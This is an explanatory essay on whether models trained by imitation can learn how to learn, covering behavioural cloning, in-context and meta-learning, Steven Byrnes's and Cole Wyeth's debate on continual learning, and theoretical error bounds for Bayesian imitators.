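# Can Models Trained by Imitation Learn How to Learn?

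## What imitation learning is and what learning to learn would mean

Imitation learning trains a model by example. A demonstrator, which may be a person or another program, performs a task while its observations and actions are recorded. The model, called the imitator, is then trained to predict the recorded actions. When it is used, the imitator takes the actions it predicts. It is never scored during training on how those actions turn out. Large language models begin as imitators in this sense, and their demonstrators are the writers of books and web pages.

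Many demonstrators are also learners. A programmer gets better at an unfamiliar codebase over a month, and a game-playing program gets better over a million games. A model trained to imitate such a demonstrator might learn only the skills shown in the recordings, or it might also learn the process that improved them. Researchers disagree about which happens, partly because they use the word "learning" for several different things.

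### Predicting actions and seeking reward

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. *LM-GRASP* (2026), which applies it to the problem of putting jobs in a good order, gives the standard formula. Suppose the recordings contain $N$ pairs, where pair $i$ consists of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took in it, and let $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ be the probability that the imitator assigns to that action. Training looks for settings $\theta$ that make the following loss small:

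$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss is zero if the imitator gives every recorded action a probability of one, and it grows as those probabilities fall. It does not depend on whether the actions were good choices.

For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The formula then becomes the one that *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives for pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. *NITP* (2026) calls next-token prediction the dominant pretraining objective for modern language models. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Companies usually train it further, often with rewards, so the abilities of a finished chatbot are not automatically evidence about imitation. They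 may still be fairly good evidence. *Tracing LLM Behavior* cites findings that pretraining supplies many of the final model's capabilities, and that later stages mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first try.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and changes so as to collect more reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, state the aim as maximising the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The procedure that changes the system after new experience is its update rule. Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, gives the example of the deep Q network of 2013, a program for playing Atari video games that starts from random settings and improves at a game without any expert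 play to copy.

### Weights, activations and context

The settings $\theta$ are the network's weights, which change during training. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes from its weights and current input, so they vary with the input even when the weights are fixed. Developers normally stop changing the weights before they release a model, and the model is then called frozen. A frozen model can get new information only from its context, the text or record of events that it can read when producing its next output.

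A frozen model can still improve at a task as its context fills up. If GPT-3 is given the lines "hello -> bonjour", "thank you -> merci" and "goodbye ->", the most likely continuation is a French word. Brown, Mann and colleagues popularised the name in-context learning for this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They typically placed 10 to 100 worked examples in GPT-3's 2,048-token context and found that accuracy on most tasks rose with the number of examples, although no weight changed. In a footnote, they left open whether the model was learning new tasks from scratch or recognising patterns from its training.

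The term "in-context learning" has since widened. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, apply it wherever earlier context lowers the loss on later predictions. Their simplest case is a memory task in which a network has to reproduce a piece of information after a delay. Working out what "it" refers to in a sentence also counts. By this definition every useful language model learns in context, so in-context learning alone is weak evidence that a model has learned how to learn.

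A frozen model also loses what it gained from its context once that context is gone. Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that a language model starts a second conversation without remembering the first, unless it has some system for keeping notes. A model whose weights keep changing carries its experience forward in them.

### Two levers

A small example shows how much depends on what the recordings contain. Imagine gambling machines with two levers each. On every machine, one lever pays out on three pulls in four and the other on one in four. The left lever is the better one on half the machines.

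Suppose first that the demonstrators are experts who know each machine's settings and always pull the better lever. The imitator has to predict each pull from the pulls and payouts before it. It can predict the first pull no better than chance, but it can predict every later pull perfectly by repeating the previous one, because the experts never switch, even after a run of bad luck. Payouts don't improve these predictions, so the imitator doesn't learn to use them. On a new machine, with no further training, it picks a lever at random and keeps pulling it. It averages 0.50 payouts per pull, the same as pulling at random, while the experts averaged 0.75.

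Now suppose the recordings come from beginners instead of experts. Each beginner alternates left and right for six pulls, then settles on whichever lever has paid more often, tossing a coin if they are tied. The first six pulls are the same in every recording. The seventh is left in half of them and right in the other half, and can be predicted only from the payouts. An imitator that ignores the payouts will predict the seventh pull correctly half the time, while one that compares them will be right about 93% of the time and err only on coin tosses. The imitator therefore has to use the payouts to lower its loss, even though the loss contains no reward. On a new machine, an imitator trained this way tries both levers, settles on the better one about nine times in ten, and from then on earns about 0.70 per pull.

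But only one prediction in each recording teaches the imitator to compare the levers. From the eighth pull onwards, it can again predict correctly by repeating the previous pull. A beginner who kept comparing the levers would give the imitator much more to learn from.

Laskin and colleagues found the same contrast in a version with ten levers and 100 pulls. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned in context which levers gave rewards when it was trained on the full learning histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm, from first failures to later success. A transformer trained on expert records did better than random guessing but could not reliably learn which levers gave rewards.

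Real experts sometimes make mistakes, so payouts carry some information about what the expert will do next. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed why an imitator may still fail to learn from its payouts. Their machine has five levers. The best pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25, while the expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Once the imitator is acting for itself, the pulls in its context are its own, but the prediction formula still counts them as an expert's choices. If it pulls lever 3, that pull multiplies the odds that lever 3 is the best, against any one rival, by 0.6/0.1, or six. If the lever then pays nothing, the failure divides the odds by 0.75/0.25, or three. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds that the lever is the best. In one of three sample runs, the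 imitator pulled lever 3 on 19 of 20 turns and collected five payouts, although lever 1 was the best.

The fix is for the imitator to stop counting its own pulls as evidence and update the odds only on the payouts. In three sample runs with this change, the imitator ended up on lever 1 each time. Training a network to behave this way is harder. Ortega and colleagues' method needs an expert available to show what they would have done in the situations the imitator gets into. Recordings alone are not enough in general, because the expert's choices depended on knowledge that the recordings leave out. This problem does not arise with the beginners, because their pulls depended only on payouts that the imitator can also see and on coin tosses that carry no information about the machine.

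### Learning a learning procedure

The beginner-copier is a tiny case of meta-learning, which means training a model on many tasks so that it learns how to learn the next one. Meta-learning has two loops. The outer loop changes the weights over a large collection of tasks, and the inner loop, as *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes it, adapts to one task from the examples in the context without changing the weights. *RL²* (2016) is an early demonstration on lever problems of this kind. A slow reinforcement learning procedure set a network's weights, and the network's activations held the state of a second, fast learner, which performed close to the best human-designed methods on new machines. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) describe the usual method for images. In each training episode, a few image classes are drawn and numbered at random,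 and the network sees some labelled examples and must label another image. Because the numbering changes every time, storing answers in the weights doesn't help, and the loss falls only if the network works out the numbering from the examples. Irie and colleagues trace this approach back to 1990 and remark that language-model researchers later rebranded it as in-context learning.

The two loops can work differently. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how neural networks combine parts into wholes, notes that the inner learner can have a different learning rate, updating procedure and built-in biases from the algorithm that trained the weights. The outer loop can also use different objectives. *RL²* used reward, and Irie and colleagues used correct labels. Laskin and colleagues' algorithm distillation uses the plain imitation loss, as *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous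 Control with Mamba* (2025) stresses. The idea of an imitator that learns is therefore not contradictory, but it is uncertain how much of a demonstrator's learning an imitator can acquire.

That doubt starts from the difference between a learner's actions and its update rule. Laskin and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a rule that maps a long history of observations, actions and rewards to probabilities for the next action. By that definition, an imitator that matched the beginner after every possible history would have copied the beginner's algorithm, whatever went on inside it. But recordings contain only some of the possible histories. Six trial pulls can produce 2⁶ = 64 patterns of payouts, so a table with 64 entries predicts the seventh pull exactly as well as a comparison of totals does. With eight trial pulls, the comparison still works, but the table has no entry for the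 longer patterns. Low loss on the recordings alone therefore can't show which of the two methods an imitator has learned.

The gap is wider for a bigger learner, such as a deep Q network, whose update rule changes its weights over millions of steps. A recording of its play shows the resulting moves but not the weights. A frozen imitator would have to produce the same later moves using only its activations, which Byrnes considers impossible in practice for long stretches of learning.

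### Three grades of learning from context

The least demanding grade is task recognition, in which the model uses the context to identify a task it already learned in training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, give the example of film reviews followed by "The sentiment is positive" or "The sentiment is negative". Such text is common on the web, so a model can identify the task from the kinds of input and label alone, without using how the reviews and labels are paired. To isolate this ability, they assigned the labels in the examples at random, so any score above chance had to come from something in the context other than the pairing. Across 16 classification datasets, even the smallest GPT-3 model they tried, with 350 million weights, scored about ten points above chance after eight randomly labelled examples. Larger models and more examples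 barely improved on that.

Task learning means using the context to learn a new task of a familiar kind. To test this, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers or letters, changed which symbol stood for which label in each prompt, and removed any wording that hinted at the task. A model could not have learned these pairings in pretraining, so to score well it had to learn them from the examples. Small models did poorly. Accuracy rose with model size and with the number of examples, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 did as well as with the real labels. Accuracy rose less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds evidence from inside the networks. Removing one set of components made task recognition collapse, while removing another set mainly reduced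 accuracy.

The boundary between these two grades is less clear than it looks in the experiments. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might be matching the new pattern to some concept from pretraining, which they say could count as an advanced form of recognition. The lever example is ambiguous in the same way. It has only two kinds of machine, and the beginner-copier met both in training, so we could fairly say that it recognises which kind it faces. Success on a new task is therefore stronger evidence of task learning when the task is further from anything in the training data.

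Open-ended learning goes further, building new skills and concepts on earlier ones, beyond anything the demonstrator showed. Lampinen's essay gives the example of a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Continual learning ordinarily means any learning that continues throughout a system's use. Byrnes reserves "real" continual learning for the open-ended kind, which he identifies by new ways of thinking rather than more facts, a capacity large enough to go from random weights to expertise, and the discovery of things that nobody in the environment was demonstrating.

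Performance that keeps rising would distinguish open-ended learning from task learning. In the discussion of his post, Byrnes proposes training an imitator on recordings of a learner that stop well before the learner has finished improving, then letting the imitator run. If it has acquired the learner's way of improving, its performance should rise past the best play in the recordings, as the learner's own did. If it levels off there, it has probably copied only the skills in the recordings. Passing this test would not be conclusive, since one would also want to see later gains depending on earlier ones. The lever task can't provide that evidence, because there is nothing more to learn once the better lever is known.

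### The question

Suppose we train an imitator, using only the imitation loss, on recordings of a demonstrator that is itself a learner. We then freeze the imitator's weights and give it tasks that were not in the recordings. The question is whether its performance improves through task learning or open-ended learning, rather than through recognition, and how long it keeps improving.

Training by imitation alone matters because a later round of reinforcement learning could have produced the ability. The trial also has to be long, because a short one can't distinguish a learner that stops learning from one that continues. The beginner-copier improves once, at its seventh pull, and never again. Up to that point, it behaves exactly like a learner that makes the same six trial pulls and then keeps comparing the levers for as long as it plays.

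## The argument that imitation cannot copy a learning process

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that no practical imitator can copy how a learner improves over the long run. He had debated the point in 2025 with Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of agents and holds that a good enough imitation of a learner must itself learn. They agree more than this suggests. Most of Byrnes's premises concern frozen transformers or the amount of computation required, and would apply equally to a model trained by reward.

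### What Byrnes counts as learning

Byrnes bases his standard on the deep Q network, the human brain and AlphaZero, a 2017 program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Each permanently changes its own weights after new experience and becomes more capable the longer it runs.

He draws on these examples for his three marks of "real" continual learning: new ways of thinking, the capacity to go from random weights to expertise, and discovery without a demonstrator. He says no set of notes could replace the 20 years that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. People invented language, mathematics and science with no one to copy.

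Byrnes applies this standard to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a million tokens of context can hold days of human learning, and that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning together "may just be enough" to produce such a country. Byrnes imagines sealing off the data center for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks human geniuses in that position would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but frozen language models would not, however long their contexts, because they couldn't understand and extend even one wholly new field from a textbook in their context. He allows that future models might match what the sealed-off humans would do in one minute, since people learn little in that time.

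This is a weaker reply to Amodei than it looks, because he wasn't describing models that nobody retrains for a century, and he told Patel that Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job. But the case does make clear that Byrnes is talking about learning that takes weeks, years or longer, so a model that picks up a new task in a few minutes wouldn't refute him.

### The Breakout case

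In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The deep Q network of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) takes screen images as input and estimates, for each action $a$ in situation $s$, the total future reward $Q(s,a)$. Suppose a move earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$. The update rule then changes the weights so as to shrink the difference

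$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This method is called temporal-difference learning. After enough such updates, the network outscored a human expert on three Atari games.

Byrnes imagines a transformer trained to predict the moves of one of these networks as the network learns Breakout over a million steps, from random weights to skilled play. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes says it will not keep improving over the next 10 million moves to a level far above anything it saw, even if all 10 million moves fit in its context.

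He grants that an ideal imitator would succeed. Solomonoff induction, which covers every computable explanation of the recordings, would settle on the deep Q network itself, including its update rule. A transformer has a much smaller hypothesis class. Training can only adjust the transformer's weights, so it ends with the frozen transformer closest to the learner, and even that one may be a poor match.

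Byrnes's next premise is that every match will be poor over a long run. He thinks people confuse the two learning algorithms involved. Gradient descent trains the transformer to predict moves, while temporal-difference learning trains the deep Q network to play. Gradient descent stops when we freeze the transformer, which can then use only its activations to reproduce what temporal-difference learning does through millions of weight changes, many of which build on earlier ones. In his view, letting the transformer write out its reasoning over 10,000 passes would make no difference.

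Byrnes argues that searching directly for the right learning algorithm, an obvious way around this problem, would take too much compute. Running even one large learner takes a lot, and the search would have to run a great many. He puts even comparatively ambitious published searches over learning algorithms at about 100 bits, which is as much information as a dozen characters of plain text and far less than a learning algorithm's source code contains.

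He concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learner will know after millions of updates is to carry them out. Anyone who does that, he says, is running the learner and no longer doing imitation learning.

The Breakout case is a flawed illustration because it involves only one learner and one game. The transformer can predict the moves by storing how Breakout is played at each level of skill, much as the copier of lever experts could repeat the previous pull. Training on the recordings wouldn't push it towards temporal-difference learning. If it stopped improving, we couldn't tell whether it was unable to copy the update rule or whether predicting the moves didn't require it. A better experiment would use thousands of deep Q networks learning many different games. Byrnes's argument should still apply there, because it is about what a frozen transformer can do at all.

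### Four claims

A reader asked Byrnes whether his post was about base models or about finished chatbots, which have also had reinforcement learning. Byrnes admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" and listed the things he believes. He thinks that language models owe most of their ability to imitation, though the post doesn't argue for that. His other claims are about learning:

- **Imitation.** Training by imitation cannot produce a continual learner.
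- **Meta-learning.** No other training objective can produce one inside a frozen model either, and that includes reinforcement learning.
- **Context.** A model will fail if its context is full of interrelated concepts that were missing from its training data. It can use concepts fluently only if they are in its weights.
- **Closed loops.** A sealed group of language models that retrain themselves on their own output will not come up with useful new concepts and get them into their weights.

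Byrnes says that the claim about meta-learning is the one that follows from his point about running the updates. The title of his post is therefore narrower than his argument, which isn't specific to imitation. He calls the claim about closed loops off-topic. A system that retrains itself would be a continual learner by his definition, because ordinary code changes its weights. How well it would work is an open question.

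The claims can be refuted separately. If reinforcement learning taught a frozen model to keep learning for months, that would refute the claim about meta-learning but not the one about imitation. A successful closed loop would refute only the last of the claims.

### The AlphaZero test

The 2025 exchange began with a safety plan by Wyeth that relies on imitating people. Byrnes doubted that an imitator could capture the way a person works things out over weeks and months. Wyeth replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes answered that the same argument applies to AlphaZero, where it sounds much less plausible. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, running a network of about 30 million weights thousands of times. After each game it adjusts those weights based on the result, and it plays tens of millions of games.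 Byrnes couldn't see how a generic network would learn to do all that from examples.

As a test, he proposed training AlphaZero at chess from an Elo rating of 0 to 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and using any or all of the versions along the way to train a transformer. The frozen transformer would then have to continue the improvement to 3500 by inference alone, with no weight changes and no games against itself. This is a very large step, since a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about three points in 1,000 games. The best engines are now rated roughly 3500. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives a rating of 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero.

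Nobody in the exchange doubted that a network can copy AlphaZero at a fixed point in its training. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that a transformer with 270 million weights reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess without search. The test is whether a network can also copy how AlphaZero improves from one version to the next.

An imitator can beat its demonstrators without learning anything as it plays. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict moves in human chess games, using only players rated below a set limit. The transformers trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the one trained with a limit of 1500 did no better than the players it imitated. The improvement came from always choosing the most likely move, in effect taking a majority vote among many players who make different blunders.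 When the transformer instead picked moves in proportion to its predictions, the advantage disappeared, as the paper's theory implies.

So a rating somewhat above 2500 wouldn't show that Byrnes's transformer had learned how to learn. The 1,000-point gap is a sensible precaution, because voting added at most 500 points, and less as the players got better. Tracking the rating over time would also help, because voting gives its whole benefit from the first game, while a learner should get stronger as it plays.

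Wyeth at first called the claim that a transformer could pass "certainly false". When Byrnes clarified that future imitators counted, Wyeth said it would work if the imitator could use the same game simulator as AlphaZero and play about as many games. He thought the imitator would not need AlphaZero's particular method of search and training.

Those conditions change the test, but I would not hold that against Wyeth, because the original is unfair.

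AlphaZero itself could not get from 2500 to 3500 without playing games, so forbidding the imitator to play holds it to a stricter standard than AlphaZero. A fairer version would let the imitator play but keep its weights fixed. Byrnes would still expect it to fail, and Wyeth's later comments suggest that he might too, if the imitator were a present-day transformer.

### Search written out as text

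The pseudonymous writer gwern disputed a narrower point, Byrnes's claim that AlphaZero's search would have to be in the source code and could not be left for a generic network to learn. Gwern replied that a search is an algorithm like any other, so a language model can write it out step by step.

His example was Go. A model can write down a position in about 720 tokens, one for each of the board's 361 points and one for its estimate of how good a move there would be. It then writes out the positions after the 14 most promising moves, and the positions after the 14 best replies to each. The 211 positions take about 152,000 tokens, which fits in a context of 200,000. The model then uses what it found to correct its estimates for the original position, for instance by raising the estimate for a move that turned out better than it first seemed. Training on the corrected estimates improves the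 model's first guesses, and the cycle repeats.

The search half of this scheme already existed. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on search trees written out as text. The trees were up to three moves deep, with up to five options at each step, and Stockfish supplied the values for chess. The trained model could write out a search and choose a move in a single call, without an outside program to guide it, and it played better when allowed a larger search. Byrnes was therefore wrong that search has to be in the source code, at least for small searches. The result also shows that an imitator can copy a process, as well as its outcomes, when the recordings spell out the steps.

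The steps of a weight update are much harder to write out. The 2013 Atari network had nearly 700,000 weights, so listing them all once, at one token each, would take up most of a million-token context. AlphaZero's 30 million would fill about 30 such contexts. Gwern's scheme avoids the problem by changing the language model's own weights after each search. Byrnes said he didn't particularly disagree with the scheme, because his point was only that something has to update the weights.

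### Choosing a learner from a family

Wyeth returned to the argument after Byrnes published his post. He wrote that he thought he agreed if Byrnes meant that in-context learning without weight changes won't be enough, though he added that this view had made his own predictions worse. But he rejected the last step of the argument. He held that training a system with only the imitation loss to run a learning algorithm is still imitation learning, and he saw no principled reason why it couldn't be practical.

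As Byrnes restated this, programmers write a learning program with some settings left open, and imitation finds the settings that best match the demonstrator. Wyeth accepted the description, and Byrnes agreed that the method could work in principle.

The lever machines show how. Suppose that a learner keeps a value $v$ for each lever, starting at zero. After a pull that pays $r$ (one or zero), it changes the value of that lever by the rule

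$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha (r - v)$$

The demonstrator usually pulls the lever with the higher value and occasionally tries one at random. We want to find its $\alpha$, the setting that controls how fast it learns. In one recording, the left lever has paid three times and then failed, and the right lever has paid on its only pull. A demonstrator with $\alpha = 0.5$ now values the left lever at 0.44 and the right at 0.50, so it will probably go right. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the values are 0.24 and 0.10, so it will probably go left. The next pull is therefore evidence about $\alpha$, and a few hundred pulls would be enough to estimate it accurately. The finished copy then keeps learning for as long as it runs, on machines that weren't in the recordings.

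But imitation supplied only one number here, and the programmers supplied everything else. To copy a human learner this way, they would need a family of algorithms that includes what a brain does, or something close to it. Wyeth concedes that imitating a continual learner already requires a very good continual learning algorithm, but adds that imitation might then produce a better learner than the one that did the imitating. Imitation can choose well among a few settings, but Wyeth and Byrnes disagree about how much more of a learning algorithm it could find. Byrnes's figure of 100 bits is relevant to that question.

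### Imitation, transformers and cost

Very little of Byrnes's argument depends on the imitation loss. The loss does penalise an imitator that learns faster than its demonstrator, because the imitator's moves would then stop matching the recordings, and training by reward has no such penalty. But this penalty limits how fast an imitator learns in the situations it was trained on, and gives no reason to think it couldn't learn as fast as the demonstrator.

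The premise about activations would hold for a transformer with any weights, but it is weaker for other architectures. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next, could in principle store another learner's billion weights in a large enough state and update them there. He is confident that no training would find such a solution in practice, and that it would run many orders of magnitude too slowly.

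That shifts the argument to efficiency, which Byrnes had discussed in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices. If it has to sort a list or store something in memory, it must build that operation out of matrix multiplications, which is far slower than using the computer's own instructions. A learning algorithm that developed inside a network during training would be slow for the same reason. Engineers would also be solving the central problem twice, once in the code that trains the network and again inside the network. Training also puts less pressure on a model to learn something during a task if it can know it beforehand.

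These are good reasons to expect that engineers will write learning algorithms themselves, but weaker reasons to think that imitation could never yield one. The 2021 essay acknowledges that they are not definitive. When a reader asked whether a transformer with 1,000 to 100,000 times the computing power of GPT-4.5 could simulate a deep Q network, Byrnes said no, because so much can build up in series over millions of steps. He did not estimate how many updates a transformer of a given size could reproduce.

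Byrnes's claim that the updates have to be run is slightly too strong, because researchers have trained networks to forecast the weights of other networks. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (2024) describes a method in which ordinary training runs for five passes through the data, a forecaster predicts what the weights would be after ten, and training resumes from the predicted weights. At best, this skips about half the training steps. *Less is More* (2025) forecasts over longer stretches and notes that earlier methods predicted weights only a few steps ahead. As recently as November 2026, *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) described the leading methods as occasional replacements for ordinary training steps. Skipping half the steps is still far short of skipping millions of them, and the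 forecasters have an easier task than Byrnes's imitator because their input includes the weights, not just moves.

The clearest remaining disagreement about what will work falls outside the post's main argument. Wyeth leans towards betting that small changes to current practice, such as retraining a language model from time to time on its own reasoning, would be enough for continual learning. Byrnes expects such closed loops to fail, but a premise about frozen weights can't support that prediction, because the weights in these systems change. When a reader pointed to a new system that seemed to make mathematical progress this way, Byrnes declined to argue the general point and said that time would tell. He did object that the system relied on a proof checker to identify valid proofs, whereas human mathematicians had managed without one.

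## Ideal imitators that consider every computable demonstrator

Wyeth claims that a good enough imitation of a learner must itself learn. Byrnes accepts an exact version of this claim, which concerns an imitator with unlimited computing power. A proof of a few lines shows that the total error such an imitator can make is limited, however long it watches.

### Weighing the candidates

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of candidate demonstrators, each with a prior weight. Each candidate is a rule that gives probabilities for the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Whenever the imitator sees the demonstrator act, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability the candidate gave that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. To act, it averages the candidates' probabilities using the current weights and draws an action from the result.

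Suppose an imitator watching the two-lever machine considers three candidate demonstrators with equal prior weight. A coin-tosser always picks a lever at random. A repeater picks its first lever at random and then repeats its previous pull with probability 0.9. A switcher also starts at random, but then, with probability 0.9, it repeats its previous pull if that pull paid and changes levers if it didn't. In the recording, the demonstrator pulls left, gets nothing and then pulls right. The three candidates assigned that second pull probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, so their weights become 0.33, 0.07 and 0.60. If the right lever now pays, the imitator predicts another right pull with probability 0.77.

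The switcher's pulls depend on the payouts, so it is a learner, though a very simple one. As the switcher's weight grows, the imitator's pulls come to depend on the payouts too.

### The bound

Suppose that the true demonstrator, $\mu$, is on the list with prior weight $w$. Multiplying the imitator's successive predictions together gives its probability $\xi$ for a whole record of $n$ actions. Because of the way the weights change, this product equals the average of the candidates' own probabilities for the record, using the prior weights. The true demonstrator supplies one term of that average and no term is negative, so

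$$\xi(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(a_1,\dots,a_n) \;\ge\; w\,\mu(a_1,\dots,a_n)$$

Taking logarithms gives $\ln(\mu/\xi) \le \ln(1/w)$. The left side is the imitator's total loss on the record, minus the loss of an observer who knew the demonstrator's rule from the start. Its average over the records that the demonstrator produces is a sum of relative entropies, one for each action:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \mu(a \mid h_t)\,\ln\frac{\mu(a \mid h_t)}{\xi(a \mid h_t)}\right] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

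Here $h_t$ is the history before action $t$. Each relative entropy is zero if the imitator's probabilities match the demonstrator's and positive otherwise. The number of actions does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound is the same for a hundred actions as for a billion. With three equally weighted candidates, the total cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.1 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

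### Every program on the list

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, that in effect puts every computer program on the list. A program of $L$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-L}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding one. Solomonoff proved the first bound on the method's errors in 1978, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts.

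In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) explains the appeal of this prior with a textbook comparison. A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would eventually type the works of Shakespeare, but a monkey at a computer would produce them sooner, because it would only need to type a program that prints them. Such a program can be shorter than the works because language has regularities. The prior therefore favours sources with regularities, and nobody has to specify those regularities in advance.

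The same weights work for programs that choose actions. If the shortest program for a demonstrator takes 1,000 bits, then $w$ is about $2^{-1000}$, and the bound is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.0007 nats per action. Even if the demonstrator never stops acting, the imitator's predictions can be off by 0.01 nats or more at most about 69,300 times on average. Writing the programs in a different language changes their lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator.

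If the demonstrator is deterministic, the bound also limits how many mistakes the imitator makes when it always guesses the most probable action. A wrong guess means that it gave the right action a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its loss. It can therefore guess wrongly at most 1,000 times, a result that Marcus Hutter proved in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. The theorem doesn't determine when those mistakes will happen. If many candidates agree with the demonstrator for the first million steps, the imitator can't tell them apart until after that.

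### A learner is one more program

The proof doesn't require the demonstrator to have a fixed level of skill. A learning algorithm, as Laskin and colleagues define it, is the kind of rule that can be a candidate. For example, the program for the deep Q network contains the code for the network and the update rule, plus a short recipe for generating the starting weights. Given a history of screens, moves and rewards, the program carries out all the updates and computes what the network would do next.

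The prior also gives more weight to the learner than to a copy of its finished skill. Suppose the learner's code takes 20 kilobytes, or 160,000 bits. Listing the nearly 700,000 weights of the trained Atari network at 16 bits each would take about 11 million bits, and the list would match the demonstrator's play at only one moment in its training. The learner's code is far shorter and matches the whole history. Its bound is about 111,000 nats, which is loose for a short record but comes to only 0.011 nats per move over ten million moves.

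An ideal imitator that predicts such a demonstrator well must therefore respond to new experience much as the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator moves on to a second game, the imitator's error count does not restart, because the same program generates the demonstrator's play there too. Wyeth's claim is therefore a theorem for an imitator that can consider every program and keep watching the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator is learning and however long the learning takes.

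### When the imitator acts

The bound averages over histories that the demonstrator produces. Once the imitator acts, it may get into situations that the demonstrator would have avoided. For example, a careful driver's records show very little about how to get out of a ditch. Candidates that make the same predictions about ordinary driving may make completely different ones about ditches, and the imitator can't use the records to choose between them.

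Small errors can also build on one another. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) cites a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. If an imitator errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the demonstrator's situations, the limit on its errors over $T$ steps of its own is about $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of $T\varepsilon$. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100 steps, the limit is ten errors instead of 0.1. Earlier theorems dealt with this by assuming that the task restarts repeatedly, but Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a world that never restarts.

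Their imitator asks the demonstrator for help when its leading candidates disagree. At each step, it ranks the candidates by current weight and keeps every one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. Only the demonstrator's choices change the weights.

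In the lever example, all three candidates are in the top set if $\alpha$ is 0.05. After the right lever pays, the lowest probability any candidate assigns to pulling it again is 0.5, and the lowest for going back to the left is 0.1, so the imitator asks for help with probability 0.4. If the right lever had failed, the repeater and the switcher would have assigned very different probabilities, so both lowest probabilities would have been 0.1 and the imitator would have asked for help with probability 0.8.

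The main theorem says that what is unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. Let $p$ be the probability that some bad event happens within $t$ steps if the demonstrator always acts. The probability that it happens with the imitator acting, and with the true demonstrator in the top set throughout, is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}, \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

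where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. The chance that the true demonstrator ever drops out of the top set is at most $\alpha/w$. The quantity $s$ also limits the requests for help, because the cubes of the asking probabilities add up to no more than $s$ on average. The imitator may never stop asking altogether, but it asks less and less often.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The true demonstrator must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic, and it must always be available to answer. Neither the world nor the demonstrator may react differently depending on who chose an action. Someone must also set $\alpha$ well below $w$, which is normally unknown.

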